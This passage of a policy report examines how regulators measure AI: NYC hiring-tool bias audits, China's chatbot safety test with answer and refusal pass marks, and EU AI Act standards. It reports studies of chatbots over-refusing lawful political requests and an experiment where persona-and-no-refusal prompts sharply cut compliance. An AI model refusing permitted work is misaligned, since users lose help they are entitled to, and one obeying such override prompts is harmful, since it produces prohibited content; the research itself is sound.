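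| Public safety events | Whether three video frames show evidence of an event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The example model's genome score, which gives equal weight to the rates of false positives and false negatives, is poor. If NIST averages the two rates, a model that gave the same answer every time would score 0.5, slightly better than the example model. The public safety score weights the same two errors unequally, so someone had to decide how much worse one is than the other. Virginia's clause left out false positives, so it did not require that decision.

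These results cannot show how the leading models compare, because in August 2026 the example model was still the only one listed. NIST (2026) plans to expand to hundreds of tasks and to publish results by model name with their uncertainty. For now, NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. It is also harder for NIST to withhold the data if a company keeps its model on its own servers, because NIST would have to send the test images there, whereas in the face recognition tests developers send their programs to NIST.

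## Hiring software in New York City: a required bias ratio

Virginia set a pass mark for face recognition without limiting false matches. For hiring software, New York City specified in some detail how to calculate a bias ratio and required employers to publish the result, but it set no pass mark.

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants, or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), the law was the first in the world to require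 bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor does this separately for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the fourteen combinations of sex and racial or ethnic category, so one audit can contain 23 ratios.

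Some tools only give each applicant a score, and the employer decides what to do with it. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit". It scores 54.3 per cent of the men and 44.7 per cent of the women above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

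The median is a poor cutoff for measuring bias if the employer interviews far fewer than half the applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 8 per cent for men and 2 per cent for women, so the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Small groups cause a different problem, because each group's ratio is its own rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the "culture fit" example, one of the two groups with the highest scoring rate consists of four men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the top rate would have risen from 75 to 100 per cent and nearly every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. The rule does not require a margin of error. It lets auditors leave out a group that makes up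 less than 2 per cent of the data, but these four men are 2.4 per cent of the 168 people in the example. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable rate.

### The four-fifths guideline

The calculation comes from federal employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a hiring test can break the Civil Rights Act of 1964 without intent to discriminate, if it disproportionately excludes Black applicants and is not properly related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. To decide which differences deserved attention, federal agencies adopted guidelines in 1978 that treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Under those guidelines, the women's ratio of 0.6 would count against the employer.

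The four-fifths ratio is "merely a rule of thumb", according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, and was never the legal definition of discrimination. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference in selection rates can still indicate discrimination if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on too few people. An employer with a low ratio can also defend a test by showing that it is job-related.

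New York adopted the ratio without the four-fifths threshold. In the department's own example, white applicants have a ratio of 0.58, and the employer may keep using the tool once it has published that figure. Federal law still applies, and it doesn't prevent a published audit from being used as evidence against the employer. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that doesn't publish could owe the city at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client with a bad ratio to risk the fine rather than publish.

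### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested how much the law had led employers to disclose. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

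The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The students found no audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but the study does not show how many of these were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had the audit done and withheld a bad result, or posted it somewhere the students did not look. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong.

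Much of the trouble comes from how narrowly the department's rule defines a covered tool. The rule applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a score counts for 40 per cent of a decision and an interview for another 40, the law does not cover the tool. Two companies can therefore use identical software, but only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. "You can sort of unilaterally opt out of it", Reid Skibell, a New York lawyer, told Law360. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

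A narrow definition is defensible, because a law that covered every spreadsheet with a formula would be expensive and hard to enforce. But an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to tell anyone or explain why. If such employers had to file a short statement, the city could have distinguished them from employers that simply did not report.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias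 audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The finding is damaging because these were the easiest cases to check, but it provides no estimate of how many other employers were ignoring the law.

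The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The state's auditors tested the city's 311 telephone line, and 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Since most test complaints were misrouted, the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and closer technical review. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had identified. The Comptroller concluded that the department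 could investigate on its own initiative but rarely had, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner around the start of 2026. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The basic duties had not changed when Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* described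 them in August 2026.

### Pooled data and missing applicants

Better enforcement would produce more published ratios, but many of the existing ones are hard to interpret. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers the 116 audits its six researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union.

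An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool, provided it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose an employer selected 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. It adds this data to a pool of 9,900 men and 9,900 women, in which half of each group was selected. The employer then publishes the pooled ratio, 0.995. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

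Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Auditors must report how many there are but leave them out of the ratio, and 83 per cent of the audits had some. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range of possible selection rates for a group if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

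In another of the department's examples, a tool advances 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving them a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and none advanced, the Black selection rate would be 170/640, or 27 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If all were Black and all advanced, the Black selection rate would be 1.27 times the white one. Under such extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios in the study could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

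If an employer lacks enough real data, its auditor may use test data. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives every group about the same rate whatever the tool does. No ratio should exceed 1, because the most selected group is the comparator, yet 54 per cent of audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator. In metrological terms, the measurement has poor reproducibility. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules define an independent auditor but set no test of competence, although a commenter had asked for professional standards in a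 submission published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

The published audits may also be more favourable than the unpublished ones. In Wright and colleagues' sample, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits they studied. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding because it counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit with 23 ratios is counted if only one is low.

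### What the ratio omits

A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample, but it would be useless for hiring. A demanding test of a skill the job requires might have a ratio of 0.7. Federal law therefore treats a low ratio as the start of an inquiry into whether the test is related to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) describes this as the question to ask of any screening device under the Civil Rights Act. New York's audit reports the ratio without examining whether the tool is related to the job. The ratio is a reasonable measure of unequal outcomes, but it has little construct validity as a measure of whether a tool is fair or effective, and some companies have advertised it as both. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features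 were "not influenced by any biases".

The case for the law is that disclosure puts pressure on employers and leaves a record. Applicants can avoid companies with poor ratios, regulators and lawyers can see figures that they would otherwise need a complaint to get, and vendors have a reason to improve their tools. The pressure on individual employers seems weak so far. The students found the audits hard to locate, none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide, and the law does not require employers to offer another way to apply. Federal action has also become less likely, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Still, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York.

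A better argument for the law is the record it created. Researchers know about the random scores, the missing applicants and the inconsistent arithmetic because the law made employers publish audits, which Gerchick and colleagues have turned into a public dataset. That record could easily have been lost, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers or auditors posted each new audit over the old one at the same web address. The researchers recommend that future laws require employers to file audits with the regulator in a standard format and keep old ones online.

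Other states have not copied the ratio. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices instead of audits. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers there will have some reason to calculate an impact ratio but will not have to show it to applicants.

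## China: numerical pass marks for chatbot safety tests

China's national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services sets pass marks, unlike New York City's law, which requires employers to publish a bias ratio but sets no limit on it. Companies report their results to the Chinese regulator when they register a service. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must contain none of 31 listed risks, including gender discrimination and incitement to separatism.

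### From legal duties to percentages

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and avoid prohibited content such as incitement to subvert the state, prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and commercial ethics, respect other people's rights, and improve transparency and accuracy. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not apply to AI that a company or university develops but does not offer to the public.

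The Measures contain no numbers, so companies could not tell from them how many bad answers were too many. In February 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, published a technical document that set pass marks, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It also turned the five duties into 31 risks in five groups. State institutes and universities helped draft it, as did companies that would have to take the test, such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei.

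The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 followed in April 2025 with the same pass marks and took effect that November. DeepSeek had joined the drafters by the time the standard came out. Its English translation is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

### A voluntary standard with a compulsory filing

The Standardization Administration of China's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classifies the standard as recommended, which is what the letters GB/T denote. The standard's main text includes the 90 per cent mark for answers, but the limits on refusals are in an appendix labelled "for reference". TC260-003 had required both.

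The pass marks get their force from the filing process. Article 17 makes the assessment compulsory, and under TC260-003 companies are to follow its method and submit the report when they file. SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes TC260-003 as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, says providers must now also satisfy GB/T 45654.

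Under TC260-003, a company that did not conform to a provision could report this and prove that another measure achieved the same safety effect. As with the EU's harmonised standards, following the document is probably easier.

Companies may assess themselves or hire an outside body. Under TC260-003, a self-assessment report must be signed by the company's legal representative and by the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part.

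### How the test works

The company begins by writing its own questions. The table shows the minimum amounts of material and the pass marks in the national standard.

| What the assessor checks | Material | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | The same questions | At least 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
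| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 questions | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 questions | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | All data of each type, such as text or images | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | All data of each type | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

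The main question bank has to cover every risk, and every language and medium the service offers. It needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups (socialist values and discrimination) and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It should update the bank at least once a month.

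An answer fails if it contains any of the risks. People read one sample of answers, and the assessor checks the other with a list of at least 10,000 keywords, a classification model (software trained to sort text into categories), or similar tools. TC260-003 had required separate keyword and classifier tests, each with a 90 per cent pass mark.

A model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, even if they all concern the same few subjects. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on separatism, a model that fails all 50 loses only about 2.5 percentage points. A model that failed every question in three categories of that size, but no others, would still score 92.5 per cent on average, though chance can shift the score on a 1,000-question test by about two points.

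Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the company samples it and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The company repeats this check after collection and filters all the data, which must then meet the pass marks in the table. The mark is stricter for checks by software than for checks by people, presumably because the company has already filtered the data with similar software and people notice problems that it misses.

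Each company writes its own questions and its own rules for judging the answers, so a score of 93 per cent may not mean the same thing at two companies. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but it does not bar those questions from the final assessment. NIST avoids this problem in face recognition by withholding its test photographs from developers.

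Results also vary with who or what judges the answers. For *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three legal experts to label a model's answers to 249 questions as compliant or not. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A single AI judge identified only 59 per cent of the answers that most of the experts considered non-compliant, while three AI judges that had learned from experts' corrections identified about 95 per cent. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for the software, so a classifier that misses non-compliant answers could make the software-judged half of the test easier to pass. People also read a sample of the answers, which provides some protection against this.

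### Why refusals need a limit too

A chatbot that declined every question would produce no prohibited content and would easily reach the 90 per cent pass mark. Virginia's face recognition clause, which ignored false matches, had the same weakness. The Chinese standard addresses this problem by testing separately for too few refusals and too many. In a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 of those it should refuse and may refuse no more than 15 of those it should answer.

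The second bank must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects. Nine concern China, including its political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", and the other four are gender, age, occupation and health. All 13 are close enough to the prohibited subjects for the questions to reveal crude filters. For instance, a company that blocked every question mentioning an ethnic minority would also block one about a minority's traditional festivals.

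Companies had a reason to filter crudely, since a prohibited answer could get them into more trouble than an unhelpful one. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported that some companies blocked everything about Xi to be safe. It also reported that chatbots from Baidu and Alibaba evaded questions about the Tiananmen incident by asking users to try another question. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a news report in which staff at groups that help companies through the process said the CAC had introduced limits on how many questions a model could decline.

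The limit is still too loose to stop a model from refusing every question on a single subject. Twenty questions on Chinese history, for example, would be 4 per cent of a 500-question bank, so a model could refuse them all and probably pass. Neither document defines a refusal, so a model that changes the subject may count as having answered.

### What the 31 risks cover

Eight of the risks come under socialist values. They include subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's health. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unreliability,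 concern services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information.

Discrimination has more entries than politics, but companies seem to prepare mainly for the political questions. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the written minimum. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, roughly half of them on political ideology and related subjects. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

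The test has reasonable construct validity as a measure of whether ordinary questions elicit content that Chinese law prohibits. It provides much less evidence about other dangers. For example, a model that can help someone write malware could still pass, because no category is devoted to that ability.

### Filings and inspections

The number of filed services grew from 663 at the start of December 2025, according to Cui and colleagues, to 1,245 at the end of October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services. Another 955 applications running on filed models had completed a simpler registration with local offices. Applications already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

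Foreign companies can take part in the filing process. According to a November 2026 headline on the site that carries Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple's AI service completed a filing for the company's tablets and laptops. The Measures let the authorities block foreign services that do not comply, and Western chatbots are blocked, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025).

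The CAC's notice gives no test scores or number of rejected applications, so it is hard to judge how strictly officials apply the pass marks. There is more evidence of inspections after launch. The Measures require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and allow regulators to suspend a service in serious cases. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the CAC reported afterwards that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Semafor reports that authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in one three-month period, though that figure measures action against content, not models.

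Outsiders also have trouble getting the text of the rules. The committee posted GB/T 45654 two months after it was issued. Two companion standards, on training data and on labelling that data, were issued in the same month as GB/T 45654, but CSET had found no public copy of either final text by December 2025.

### How the models behave in independent tests

Cui and colleagues asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. Most of the questions came from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard. Under TC260-003, 98.0 per cent of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 were compliant, as were 96.8 per cent of those from Moonshot's Kimi-K2. Five of the 11 foreign models also reached the threshold, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 at 98.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 95.7 per cent. Two older Chinese models fell below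 the threshold.

Foreign developers had no obvious reason to train for this test, so a large part of it probably measures caution that developers in many countries try to build into their models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on socialist values and the Chinese constitution, and narrow on commercial violations. A single pass mark for all the risks hides this difference. In another experiment, added instructions gave the model a dangerous persona and forbade it to refuse. Average compliance fell from 97.0 to 90.6 per cent for the Chinese models and from 88.6 to 61.4 per cent for the foreign ones. The standard tells companies to monitor for malicious inputs but does not require prompts like these in the question banks.

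Pan and Xu measured how often nine models refused to answer 145 questions about Chinese politics, many on subjects the government is known to censor. They asked each question in 100 conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent, while the foreign models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. Of the Chinese models tested, only the ChatGLM version was released before the Measures took effect. Models also gave some false answers, and one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

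These rates do not show that the models broke the 5 per cent limit, because a company would put many of the questions in its "refuse" bank. On 30 less sensitive topics the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller, a pattern the two refusal tests would encourage. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals. Differences in training data probably explain part of the gap, but the gap was much larger than the difference in each model's refusal rate between questions in Chinese and in English.

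A later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), controls better for general caution. It used requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or invented place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising supported the government.

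The models also refused some simple criticism of the government, although they could distinguish criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers restrict too much because they risk more by restricting too little. The limit on wrongful refusals was meant to counter that incentive, but it does little to prevent refusals of criticism of government policy, because that is not among the 13 subjects companies must include in the second bank.

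### The cost to developers and the government's reasons

Developers complain mainly about the amount of work involved. An employee of a Beijing start-up told Asia Business Daily that the company's model had almost no restrictions of its own, so the company put a lot of effort into filtering. Experts told the paper that removing sensitive material from training data is difficult because models learn from vast amounts of English text. Agencies now prepare companies for the assessment much as tutors prepare students for an exam, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Such coaching may make a model more compliant in general, or only better at the kinds of question the coaching covers. A group of Chinese legal scholars, two of whom worked on the study by Cui and colleagues, has called for regulation that is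 more "transparent, efficient, and workable".

The government says it aims to give equal weight to development and security. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, attributes the strict controls to concern that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. But the government also wants a competitive industry. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that officials loosened restrictions to help the economy between 2022 and early 2025, the period in which the Measures and TC260-003 appeared. This economic aim may explain why the Measures exempt research and the standard penalises excessive refusals. Semafor reports that some officials still worry about regulating too much.

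Pass marks give companies a target they can plan for and let the CAC delegate most of the testing. But the CAC then has to rely on companies' own questions and judges, unless it checks the results itself.

### Severe risks and AI agents

TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the national standard left the passage out. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, is meant to guide later standards, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

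A 2026 revision of the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment. *Boiling the Frog* describes further plans for agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. These include filing requirements, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, and a mandatory security standard that was not yet final when the paper appeared in May 2026. Unlike GB/T 45654, that standard would bind companies directly. Its drafters will need a different kind of test, because an agent can delete a file or send money without writing a prohibited sentence.

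## The EU AI Act: technical standards and a computing threshold

China's national standard sets pass marks for a chatbot's answers. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many more kinds of AI but sets far fewer numerical thresholds. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and it leaves European standards bodies to work out how companies should measure that. For general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task, it sets a threshold based on how much computing went into training the model, which is only an indirect guide to what the model can do.

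### Accuracy without a number

Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that other EU laws already require an outside body to check, such as lifts or medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams, deciding who gets credit, or identifying people by their faces.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". A robust system keeps working despite errors, faults or unexpected inputs. The article sets no minimum level for any of these properties. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, with help from metrology bodies and others. It also requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

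Leaving out a minimum made sense because the article applies to hundreds of uses. An error rate that might be tolerable in software for marking spelling tests would be unacceptable in a device that looks for tumours.

Without an agreed method, however, a declared accuracy can be true and still mislead. Suppose software watches 10,000 online exams for signs of cheating, a use the Act lists as high-risk, and 100 of the students cheat. The software flags 80 of the cheats and 3 per cent of the 9,900 honest students, which is 297 people. It classifies 9,683 students correctly, so the provider can declare an accuracy of 96.8 per cent. Yet nearly four in five of the students it flags are honest, and a program that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate.

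A university would learn more from the share of cheats caught (80 per cent) and the share of flagged students who had cheated (21 per cent). Article 15 doesn't require the provider to report either figure, but a standard could.

### From a request to the Official Journal

Harmonised standards for high-risk AI can give a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*.

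The process starts with a request from the European Commission, which asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The work went to JTC 21, a joint technical committee the two bodies had set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. The committee's drafts go to a public enquiry and then, normally, to a formal vote of the national members.

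European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and do not draft the standards. Seven were registered with JTC 21 in February 2026, when the Commission described its role to the European Ombudsman. Five of the seven came from the regulation and compliance unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act.

Once the standards bodies deliver a finished text, the Commission reviews it against a checklist it agreed with them. The text has to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Any tests in it have to be reproducible, appropriate, and able to show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. American judges demanded much the same of the crash test dummy in 1972, but only after manufacturers had sued, whereas European officials are supposed to apply the criterion before a test has any legal effect. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites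 the standard in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems, which include face recognition software, may assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards. If no such standards exist and the Commission has issued no substitute, they must have an outside body do the assessment.

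If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" under Article 41 instead. These give the same presumption of conformity as a standard, but they put more pressure on companies to follow them, because a provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

By February 2026 the standards bodies had missed two deadlines, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It said that it valued the consensus of industry and society, might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It probably also held back for practical reasons, because it would have had to solve the same measurement problems as JTC 21 and had mobilised only about a dozen officials to review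 the committee's drafts.

### Three years of delay

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared, and set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August, but JTC 21 missed that too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

When the Commission reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The right level of detail is hard to set, because a standard that covers both exam software and tumour detectors will be vague unless it deals with them separately, which makes it very long.

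JTC 21 also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to meet the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. The Commission rejected the standard for this purpose, largely because its definition of risk differs from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, a company that makes a steady profit selling a biased hiring tool might see little risk, even though the tool harms the applicants it wrongly rejects.

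In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aimed at having the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the work would finish the six most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go back to its working group for final comments and on to the public enquiry. If the enquiry approved a draft, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version.

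Skipping the vote saves months. But the standard could then be published with a faulty test, even if a national body had pointed out the fault during the enquiry, and the fault would stay until the revision. The Commission's review would be the last chance to stop the test from gaining legal effect.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed deadlines in the Act. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation's introduction lists late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities among the reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The regulation, dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the Annex III duties would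 have begun.

The same regulation calls for more standards to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These standards are to build on the Act's harmonised standards, nearly all of which were still unfinished.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of them, EN 18286, in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the request and 18 months after the original deadline.

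CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as setting requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI, meaning the procedures by which it designs, tests, documents and monitors its products. The standard does not measure the AI systems themselves. An auditor can confirm that the maker of the exam software has a testing procedure and follows it, even if the software flags four honest students for every one who cheats.

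In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements on a product's properties to requirements on the company that makes it. Quality management is a legitimate exception, because Article 17 of the Act regulates the company. The quality management standard was also probably easier to finish, since standards bodies have decades of experience with the subject and much less with the accuracy of AI.

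### The drafts that concern measurement

Four other documents deal directly with how to measure an AI system. All four were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. In October, EN 18286 was still the only requested standard that had been completed and cited.

Two of the drafts cover methods for evaluating accuracy in a particular field. The European draft prEN 18281 is for computer vision systems, which interpret images, and the international draft ISO/IEC 23282 is for systems that process language. ISO/IEC 4213 covers measuring performance on more general tasks: sorting items into categories, predicting numbers, grouping similar items and making recommendations. Exam software that labels students as suspicious or not is sorting them into categories, so this draft could determine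 which figures its maker should report.

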